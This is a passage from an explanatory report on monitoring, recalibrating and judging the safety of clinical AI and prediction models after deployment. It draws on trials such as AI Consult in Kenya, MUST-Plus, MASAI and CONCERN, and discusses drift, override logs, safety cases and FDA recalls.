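Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Despite training and worked examples, their agreement on whether a note contained an error was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). A hospital that has one expert review each draft could easily mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the model.

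Reviews of AI Consult's first version differed even more. Penda's own team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the independent review mentioned earlier, found harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in Penda's sample would have been about 0.03%, so the gap must come mostly from differences in the reviewers, their definitions of harm or the cases. One physician accounted for 10 of the 37 concerns rated as major.

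Automated graders are cheaper, and Korom's team tested two, GPT-4.1 and o3. Both agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. But their ratings implied that AI Consult had reduced treatment errors by 22% and 19%, compared with 13% from the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that score well with a language model. The length of the notes could also matter, since *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) lists verbosity bias among the known faults of such graders.

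A hospital can correct for a grader's errors if it measures them against expert reviews. Suppose a grader flags 90% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones. If 5% of drafts are bad, it flags 14% of all drafts (4.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly). The true rate is then

(flagged share − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

If a vendor update lowers the grader's false-flag rate to 5%, the share of drafts flagged falls to about 9% even though the drafts haven't changed. The hospital should therefore keep the grader's version fixed or measure its errors again after each update.

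### Edits as overrides

When a clinician corrects an AI-written draft, the edit is a form of override. A hospital can record edits by saving both the draft and the signed version, but the share of words changed is a poor measure of safety. Replacing "no known allergies" with "allergic to penicillin" could save a life, yet it changes far fewer words than cutting two paragraphs of repetition. Reviewers therefore have to sort a sample of edits into corrections of fact, additions and changes of style.

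A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they did not read it, so the hospital also has to audit a random sample of unedited drafts, as it does with accepted alerts.

In the review of AI Consult's first version, clinicians wrote the notes themselves and then asked for advice, so an edit meant accepting the advice rather than overriding it. In 62% of encounters, they changed nothing in response to the advice. In 362 encounters, they left a potentially harmful plan in the final note although the tool had given helpful guidance.

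Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In many of the cases rated as major concerns, the tool had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note, so the clinician could follow the advice by changing nothing.

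### The later trial

The randomized trial mentioned earlier tested whether the newer version's better notes led to better outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, but neither result shows a clear effect.

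The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit or a rare harm. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. A few such cases would matter greatly to the patients but barely change the trial's average result.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A log that counted partial responses as acceptance would put acceptance at 77%. But the panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. The other 716 must include at least 484 of the 768 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully or partly, since they ignored it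 in only 232.

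## Responding to an alarm

An alarm may come from an input check, a control chart, a cluster of overrides or a rerun of fixed test cases. It shows that something has changed but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. A technician has to fix a broken laboratory feed, but nothing needs repair if fewer patients are deteriorating because nurses act on the alerts. The hospital first has to decide whether staff can keep using the model while it looks for the cause.

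### When to suspend use first

The hospital should suspend the model at once if a fault could make the scores badly wrong without staff noticing. Such faults include a missing main input, a laboratory value in the wrong unit, or scores attached to the wrong patients. A gradual fall in sensitivity from 60% to 48% is a weaker reason to suspend it, because the alerts still precede nearly half of the deteriorations and the paper score that would replace them may do worse.

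*High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to define stop thresholds in advance and to revalidate a suspended tool before switching it back on. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that had to be deactivated during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients.

When a hospital suspends a model, it should hide the alerts but keep the model scoring in the background. This gives the hospital a second silent trial, in which the alerts do not influence outcomes.

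### Two checks a week at the Mayo Clinic

Faust, Wilson and colleagues, in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe two years of running a monitoring system. Their model, Control Tower, predicts which inpatients need palliative care, using 126 inputs and running about 80,000 times a day. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's developer did not take a turn, because their job was to retrain the model when necessary.

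The team used four colors to tell clinicians about the model's state. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant staff should use their discretion, for example because the scores were a day old. Red meant they should not use the tool, for example because an input was completely missing.

The team published a sample of 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023. Thirteen were technical faults, such as a delayed database update, an expired certificate or an unannounced server restart. In the other case, troponin tests seemed to be getting rarer because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that was not linked to the model's existing input. The team linked the code and did not need to retrain the model.

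This is a good reason to look for data faults first, but they are probably overrepresented in the sample. The team had no outcome data, so it could hardly have found a loss of accuracy. It had planned to collect outcomes, but other work took priority. The model's mean predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to more than 3.5 points in two years. Without outcome data, nobody can tell whether more patients needed palliative care or the model had drifted.

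### Finding the cause

The investigation described below starts by checking the data. This is the quickest check, and no later analysis is reliable if the data are wrong.

| Possible cause | Record that settles it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Counts of missing, impossible and old values; dates of software and laboratory changes | Repair the feed |
| Changed patients | Mix of ages, diagnoses and wards; calibration within each group | None if each group is still well calibrated |
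| Changed practice | Dates of new guidelines and treatments; rates of tests and orders | Recalibrate or refit if the change will last |
| Changed label | A separate count for each part of the event; a sample of charts | Correct the definition of the event |
| Effect of the model | Calibration above and below the alert threshold; the log of responses; randomly withheld alerts | Leave the model alone |
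| Loss of accuracy | Calibration curve and AUROC, once the other causes are excluded | Recalibrate, refit or replace |

Two months after the example hospital opens its step-down unit, the model has predicted 100 deteriorations and the hospital has recorded 60. The counts of missing and old values are normal, so the feed is probably sound. The mix of patients has not changed, and no new treatment has come in. Counted separately, deaths on the ward are steady at 20, but ICU transfers have dropped from 80 to 40. The other 40 patients are in the step-down unit's records, so the label has changed.

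The hospital should therefore count step-down transfers as events, after reading a sample of charts to check whether the new unit also takes patients who would previously have stayed on the ward. If it had recalibrated the model instead, most predicted risks would have fallen by about 40%. The predicted risk for the patient in bed 12 would have fallen from 13% to about 8%, and her nurse would have received no alert.

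A model's performance can also fall because the event it predicts becomes less common. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts hospitalization or death within 90 days for more than 5 million US veterans. Staff treat the 10% with the highest scores as high-risk. Between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value in this group fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The researchers link the drift to a drop in the event rate and to changes in inputs during the pandemic, such as more telehealth and fewer office visits.

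The published figures suggest that the main cause was the fall in the event rate from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model caught 48% of events in both years, so at this threshold it was identifying high-risk veterans about as well as before. At an event rate of 3.0%, a model that flags 10% of patients and catches 48% of events has a positive predictive value of 0.48 × 3.0/10, or about 14%, regardless of any change in its inputs. Recalibration would not have changed whom the model flagged, because the same veterans would still have been in the top 10%.

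### Repairs, from least to most invasive

The smallest fix is to change the threshold or the rule for sending alerts, which leaves the predicted risks unchanged. The hospital in Bern did this after doctors reported frequent BEACON alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. It stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour, which made up 16.5% of all alarms.

That rule also silences correct warnings. More than half of the 212 patients later had circulatory failure, and these patients had first-hour alarms about as often as the others, so perhaps half of the silenced alarms were for patients who did deteriorate. Silencing them should do little harm while a doctor is at the bedside, as long as patients still at risk trigger a visible alarm soon afterwards. If a silenced alarm also starts BEACON's usual quiet period, the first visible alarm could come much later, so the hospital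 needs to check how the two rules interact.

Intercept-only recalibration shifts every predicted risk by the same amount in log-odds:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

Full logistic recalibration also corrects the spread:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The hospital estimates a and b from its own outcomes, as in a calibration check, and applies them to future patients. For the 1,000 invented patients with predicted risks of 5%, 20% and 60%, intercept-only recalibration would change nothing, because the predicted total number of events was already right. Full recalibration gives a = −0.91 and b = 0.42, which changes the three risks to about 10%, 18% and 32%, compared with observed rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Neither method changes the order of patients as long as b is positive, so the AUROC stays the same.

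Refitting estimates the weight of every input again. Replacement means a different model, and withdrawal means going back to care without one.

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold or alert rule | Who gets an alert, and when | Stored scores with outcomes, and a clinical decision |
| Intercept only | The average risk | Fewest events; with 150, the average is accurate to within about 15% |
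| Intercept and slope | The average and the spread | More events, at low and high risks; with 150 in the example, the slope was uncertain by 0.14 either way |
| Refitting | The weight of every input | A large recent dataset, with more events for more inputs |
| Replacement | The whole model | A new validation and silent trial |
| Withdrawal | Care itself | Evidence that the model is no better than the fallback, and a working fallback |

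Any repair that re-estimates patients' risks should use outcomes from patients whose care the alerts did not affect. Recalibrating on patients who were treated because of an alert can bring back the events that the alerts prevented.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points to a closed test procedure for choosing among these methods. The procedure uses statistical tests to find the simplest update that fits the new data about as well as a full refit. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones.

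### Recalibrating MUST-Plus

MUST-Plus is a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of malnutrition. Five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York have used it since 2020 to help dietitians decide whom to see first. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes how researchers recalibrated it on about 49,600 patients from 2021 and 2022, then tested the recalibrated model on 17,278 patients from 2023. Dietitians diagnosed malnutrition in 23% of the second group.

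| | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | −1.17 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Calibration slope | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average calibration error | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The original model discriminated well, with a C-index (equivalent here to the AUROC) of 0.81. But the risks it predicted were too high on average (a negative intercept) and too close together (a slope above 1). The article's methods section states the meaning of a negative intercept backwards. Shifting the intercept removed most of the error.

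Part of the original overestimation may come from the researchers' use of each patient's highest score during the admission, which tends to make a model appear to overestimate. The researchers also included only patients whom a dietitian had assessed, so the results may not apply to everyone the model scores.

Full recalibration changed the classification of patients considerably.

| | Before | After |
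|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.80 |

About 4,000 of the patients in the test were malnourished. At these rates, the original model would miss about 1,000 of them and the recalibrated one about 2,600, but the recalibrated model would raise about 2,500 fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose because most patients were not malnourished, so the false alarms avoided outnumbered the extra missed cases.

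The thresholds explain the loss of sensitivity. Each hospital had chosen its own, between 44% and 58%, to suit the original, inflated scores. The researchers seem not to have lowered the thresholds along with the scores, since they suggest lower thresholds as a way to regain sensitivity. The formula above reduces an original score of 60% to about 35%, which moves a patient with that score from above every hospital's threshold to below all of them.

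If the hospitals converted their thresholds with the same formula, 44% would become 18% and 58% would become 33%. The model would then flag the same patients as before, with a sensitivity of 0.75, and the displayed risks would be about right. A hospital could also choose a new threshold on clinical grounds. If the risks are accurate, choosing a threshold of 50% means judging that one unnecessary dietitian visit does as much harm as one missed case, which few clinicians would accept. Choosing 20% means accepting four unnecessary visits to find one case.

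The drop in sensitivity matters less if dietitians simply work down the list from the highest score, because recalibration keeps the order the same.

The errors differed more by sex than by race.

| | Women | Men | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept before | −1.49 | −0.88 | −1.07 | −1.17 |
| Slope before | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Real risk at a score of 50% | 18% | 29% | 26% | 24% |
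| Intercept after | −0.11 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Slope after | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The third row follows from the published intercepts. A woman with a score of 50% had a much lower real risk than a man with the same score. Discrimination did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, so a fairness check that used only the C-index would have missed the difference in their calibration. After recalibration, sensitivity in women was only 0.27. (The article also gives it as 0.95, which must be the specificity.)

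The gap between men and women almost disappeared, which implies that the researchers fitted a separate correction for each group. A single correction for everybody would have left the two intercepts about 0.6 apart, so a hospital that copies the overall figures should not expect to remove the gap. Separate corrections would remove it, but the hospital would have to justify giving two patients with the same inputs different risks because of their sex or race.

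### Updating on a schedule or automatically

Some models get routine updates, with or without an alarm. QRISK, the British cardiovascular score, is updated yearly, while EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, went 13 years between versions. Jenkins and colleagues note that even a new version can be out of date. If an event becomes steadily more common over five years, a model built on all five years of data is calibrated to the middle of that period.

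The strongest evidence for automatic updating comes from a period of rapid change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested the method on COVID-19 patients at 12 Northwell Health hospitals in New York. The researchers built a model on patients from March and April 2020, then applied it to the next 25,677 patients, up to April 2022. Survival to 28 days rose from 77% to 89% between the two periods. After every 500 patients, a program checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the integrated calibration index (ICI) was above 0.03. It waited 28 days for outcomes before each update, as a real hospital would have to.

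| Method | ICI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Refitting with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 |

Without updates, using the model would have been worse than treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever was better, over a wide range of thresholds. All three methods corrected most of the error, and the simplest did nearly as well as the others. However, Northwell's staff used the survival calculator for triage and palliative care, so it may have influenced some of the outcomes that the program learned from.

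Updating a model that has not drifted can make it worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a population with a constant event rate, and every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. Each update added the random variation of a small new sample to a model that was already right. When the event rate did change, quarterly updates performed better than a single update or no update.

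Refitting was often impossible with small samples. In one scenario, a new treatment was introduced and few patients had both the treatment and a relevant illness. The researchers could refit the model in only 5% of simulated datasets at the first attempt and 32% at the third. Bayesian updating, which combines the old weights with the new data, worked better in this scenario, but a single update on a million real records took 12 to 24 hours.

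The same study applied these methods to a model of COVID-19 deaths in the UK. After recalibration on data from August to October 2020, when deaths were low, the model had a calibration intercept of 3.16 in the following winter wave, meaning there were roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original model had an intercept of 0.56, meaning there were fewer than twice as many. The refitted model was much better calibrated that winter, with an intercept of −0.04, but in the next period the original model was the best calibrated. Recalibration assumes that the next few months will resemble the last few, which is a poor assumption in an epidemic.

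Automatic updating can also hide a fault. If Control Tower had retrained itself while troponin results were disappearing, it could have learned a false link between a missing result and the need for palliative care. Faust and colleagues considered continuous learning but did not adopt it, partly because of this risk and partly because they had no outcomes to learn from. A middle course is to update the model when a drift detector raises an alarm. Subasri and colleagues found that this improved their Toronto model's performance during the pandemic. For most hospitals, the safest policy is probably to monitor continuously but update only after a person has found the cause of the alarm.

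### A new baseline after each change

After a repair, the old alarm limits may no longer be valid. If the example hospital lowered its threshold from 10% to 7%, alerts could easily exceed the limit of 16% of admissions even if nothing was wrong. If it recalibrated the model and kept the old CUSUM running, the chart would still contain the excess from before the repair and might raise a false alarm. Even Bern's small change removed about a sixth of the alarms that doctors saw, a drop that would look like drift on a chart.

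*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a model's performance claim after any retraining, change of threshold or change in how data reach the model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, calls for developers to repeat every test they ran before the first launch. For a commercial product, the hospital also has to ask the vendor whether the regulator's authorization covers the change.

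The hospital has to measure the new baseline on patients it did not use for the repair, because the recalibrated model will have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 by construction on the data used to estimate a and b. The recalibrated MUST-Plus had a slope of 0.88 when the researchers tested it on later patients, so the correction had gone slightly too far. Running the old and new versions on the same patients shows which patients would have had a different alert. The hospital should also keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

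Frequent updates make it harder to collect this evidence. The example hospital based its first baseline on 250 deteriorations, which took five months to collect. If it recalibrated every three months, each version would be in use for only about 150. Jenkins and colleagues argue that such a hospital has to validate the updating system as a whole instead of each version, but they also say that methods for doing so are lacking. A hospital with few events therefore has good reason to update rarely.

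## What else a judgement of safety needs

Once the example hospital has repaired its model and measured a new baseline, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to keep using. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

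The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and Britain's railways, armed forces and petrochemical industry later adopted them. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that two NHS standards now cover safety cases for health software. The argument in a safety case is usually about risk, so the hospital has to show that it has understood and dealt with every relevant danger, which is harder than showing that it followed a technical standard.

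### A safety case for the ward alerts

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence, and arguments that connect the two. It should also list its "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, describes three types. Each could apply to the deterioration model:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a rise in deaths on wards that have the alerts.
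- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, ICU transfers stopped being a full count of serious deteriorations when the step-down unit opened.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. The predicted risks may be accurate, for instance, without it following that acting on them helps anyone.

The hospital might claim that, for adults on its general wards, care with the alerts is at least as safe as care with the paper early warning score. The argument for this claim needs six steps.

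| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it | Do the three records support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are right for these patients | Calibration in the silent trial | An observed rate far from 10% among patients with scores near 10% | Yes |
| The risks stay right | Input checks and control charts | A lasting alarm that the nurses' response cannot explain | Partly, because the alerts change the outcomes |
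| Nurses see the alerts and judge them well | Override log, linked to outcomes | Equal rates of deterioration after rejected and accepted alerts | Partly, because the log omits errors that staff accepted |
| An earlier response helps patients | Outcomes of similar patients without alerts | The same outcomes in both groups | No |
| Responding to false alerts does little harm | Complications in both groups | More complications with alerts | No |
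| Other patients do not wait longer for care | Waiting times with and without alerts | Longer waits with alerts | No |

The hospital could have excellent evidence for the first three steps and still be harming patients. It has 90 false alerts a month, and if each takes a nurse 20 minutes, nurses lose 30 hours a month that they would have spent with other patients.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that writing a safety case helps to expose unstated assumptions. The fourth step, for example, seems so obvious that a project team might never write it down, let alone test it. But the people who built the system or run the service usually write the safety case, so the hospital should ask somebody who had no part in choosing the model to look for defeaters.

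### Which record would show which failure

| Failure | Which of the three records would show it | What else could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong risks | Calibration checks | Outcomes of patients whose alerts the hospital withheld |
| Changed patients | Monitoring of inputs and outcomes | Notice of new wards, services or referral rules |
| Ignored alerts | Override log, if it includes display and opening times | Interviews with staff |
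| Accepted errors | None | Expert audit of a random sample of accepted outputs |
| Delayed care | None | Waiting times on wards with and without alerts |
| Harm from needless treatment | None | Chart review for obvious cases, a trial for the rest |
| Unequal harm | None, although calibration by group shows unequal errors | A trial that reports outcomes by group |

Care can be delayed when a nurse leaves one patient to answer a false alert about another, or when staff take a low score as reassurance and react more slowly to a patient who looks unwell. Neither delay appears in the override log.

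Some patients can come to more harm than others even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. If the surgical wards answer alerts within five minutes and the understaffed medical wards take an hour, medical patients could come to more harm even though the calibration curves for the two groups look the same.

### How common a harm can be without appearing

Suppose the hospital reviews 3,000 alerts and finds no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives the same 3/n limit as in the audit of accepted outputs:

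(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 uses, p is 0.001, so serious harm could still occur in 1 in 1,000 alerts. The hospital has 1,440 patients with alerts a year, so that would mean one or two serious harms a year. Collecting the 3,000 alerts would take 25 months. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 alerts without a serious harm, which would take about 21 years.

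The calculation assumes that reviewers would have noticed every harm. If they would notice only a fraction s, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). The rate could then be as high as 1 in 500 if they would notice half of the harms, or 1 in 100 if they would notice a tenth. Reviewers would probably notice a severe allergic reaction to a drug given after a false alert. They would be much less likely to connect a death in the next bay with the nurse's absence. The limit also applies only to the version of the model and the kinds of patient in the sample.

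Harms that also happen without the model are even harder to detect. Some patients die on any ward, so the hospital cannot rely on seeing no deaths and has to compare death rates. If needless treatment raised deaths from 1.0% to 1.1% of admissions, a trial would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The example hospital would take 27 years to admit that many.

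The Kenyan trial of AI Consult illustrates both problems. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe because reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to it. With about 4,700 patients in the group that had the tool, zero attributed events is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The trial also directly compared deaths and hospital admissions, which occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these outcomes by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled them.

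### An alert that was right and did not help

A randomized trial can test the steps in the safety case that the hospital's own records cannot. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The alerts told clinicians that a patient had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Among 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, according to the NHS's summary of the trial. The relative risk was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13).

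Clinicians responded to the alerts by ordering more urine and creatinine tests and recording the injury more often, Physician's Weekly reports. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alerts caused that difference, they led to one extra death for every 14 patients. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the comparison covered only a small part of the trial.

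Wilson had no clear explanation for the deaths. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), he asks whether staff gave too much intravenous fluid or became distracted, and says that most institutions would not test such alerts systematically. The hospitals' ordinary records would probably have looked reassuring, because the alerts described an injury that had already happened, so they were rarely wrong, and staff acted on them.

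### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The most encouraging recent result for a hospital like the one in the example is from the 2025 trial of CONCERN, the warning score built on nurses' documentation. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the score or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu reports a 36% lower hazard of death (interval 22% to 47%) after adjustment, based on 60,893 hospital encounters.

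The adjusted figure is the better guide, because the mix of units may account for some of the raw difference. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 9 intensive care units had the score and 12 did not, and patients in intensive care die more often.

A trial of a kidney-injury model had a less favorable result. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find patients at risk before their kidneys failed. They randomly assigned 180 of them to an early visit from a kidney specialist or to usual care. Kidney injury developed in 42% of the early-visit group and 36% of the usual-care group, and 8 patients in the first group and 6 in the second died in hospital. Neither difference was significant, and the trial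 was far too small to compare deaths. The score had done well in an earlier validation at another health system, so its accuracy was probably not the main problem. Doctors were less likely to follow the specialists' advice after an early visit than after an ordinary consultation.

In an earlier trial, doctors also often declined to act on a model that accurately predicted blood clots in children. They accepted its recommendation to start blood thinners less than 26% of the time because they feared bleeding, and outcomes did not improve (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2023). An override log would have recorded the low acceptance rate, but it could not have shown whether the doctors' caution protected the children or put them at risk.

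In mammography, the MASAI trial in Sweden provides unusually strong evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women. For half, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. For the rest, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
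|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not detect and a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found by screening, because some of the extra cancers that AI finds might never have caused harm. If finding the extra cancers benefits patients, there should be fewer interval cancers.

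The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening would increase the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20% compared with standard screening, a limit set in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Even among more than 100,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers. The result is still valuable because the radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read.

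Some devices work well in tests but make little difference once clinics have them. A UK trial compared 96 general practices given AI-enabled stethoscopes that detect heart disease with 109 practices without them. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that, across all the patients, the stethoscopes did not significantly increase the detection of heart failure. The headline of Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* gives a different impression, although the article reports the same finding.

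These mixed results are not unusual. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to do better than standard care. They argue that hospitals should evaluate an "intervention ensemble", meaning the model, its threshold, its users and the care that follows. The claim about the ward alerts covers such an ensemble, because it includes the nurse's examination and the call to the doctor as well as the score.

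### Comparisons without randomization

A good override log lets a hospital compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with those whose alerts they did not, but this comparison is not a substitute for a trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a similar comparison of ward patients. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of these patients and 2.07% of the others.

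The difference may have little to do with the alerts. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would count in the group without a response. Staff may also have responded less to patients who were already dying. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, but adjusting for age or illness cannot remove the bias from counting these early cardiac arrests in the group without a response.

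Comparing outcomes before and after a tool is introduced is better, but still leaves the tool's effect uncertain. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, describes 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that introduced alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. That is a 24% drop in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so part of the improvement came from a change in the patients. New staff or better treatments could explain more of it.

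### Incident reports and recalls

An incident reporting system can collect rare cases from many hospitals, but it cannot give a rate of harm because nobody counts how often people use each device.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned either a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes or a home glucose meter. The makers of these products may report more diligently than others, so the products may not be the most dangerous. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. The database listed two deaths, but both reports indicated that the device was not to blame.

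Reports leave out drift and poor performance in one group of patients, and they can also be slow. Price cites research on medical devices of all kinds in which almost a third of reports were late, mostly by more than six months. Manufacturers submit nearly 97% of reports, so very few come from hospital staff, who see how a tool disrupts their work. This gap is serious because reported problems with how people used AI devices were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults.

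Even a detailed report of harm rarely establishes its cause. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two people who had strokes and have sued, blaming the AI in a surgical navigation system. The system's owner says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. Reuters could not determine who was right.

Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, but they come late. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, typically 458 days after authorization. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching incident report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in 18 European countries, so a hospital that relied on those sources would have had no warning of these recalls.

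Twelve recalled devices had recorded problems with how people used them, and 11 had recorded software faults. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This comparison is more informative than the finding in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the market by a route that does not require clinical studies, so the same may be true of devices that have not been recalled.

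The absence of a recall is weak evidence of safety, particularly for software. The study behind the Association's article counted 182 recalls of 60 AI devices by November 2024, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), but it left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Ren's team found that 2.1% of standalone software products had been recalled, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software and hardware. Standalone software may be safer, or its makers may fix more faults through routine updates.

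### Why hospitals still have to rely on monitoring

Even if only a trial can show that alerts help patients, a hospital has reasons not to wait for one. Trials take years, and each one tests a particular version of the system in a particular place.

| Trial | Recruitment began | Results appeared | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churpek and colleagues | March 2019 | July 2026 | One risk score and specialist visits at one US hospital |
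| Gommers and colleagues | April 2021 | January 2026 | One version of a mammography product in Sweden |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April 2025 | Summer 2026 | GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics |

The pandemic interrupted the first of these trials for more than two years. The mammography product was Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The Kenyan trial was quick, but OpenAI had newer models by the time the results appeared. No hospital could run a new trial for every update, and the kidney-injury alerts suggest that even an unchanged system can have different effects in different hospitals. A completed trial also can't detect later faults, such as a broken laboratory feed.

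Monitoring can, however, show whether the conditions of a trial still hold. Suppose a trial found that the example hospital's alerts reduced deaths, and the vendor then updated the model. The hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 admissions. If the new version flags 112 of the 120 patients the old one flagged, plus 10 others, only 18 patients would be treated differently. The trial's result probably still applies, as long as nurses respond as often and as quickly as they did in the trial. If only 60 patients were flagged by both versions, the trial would be weak evidence about the new one.

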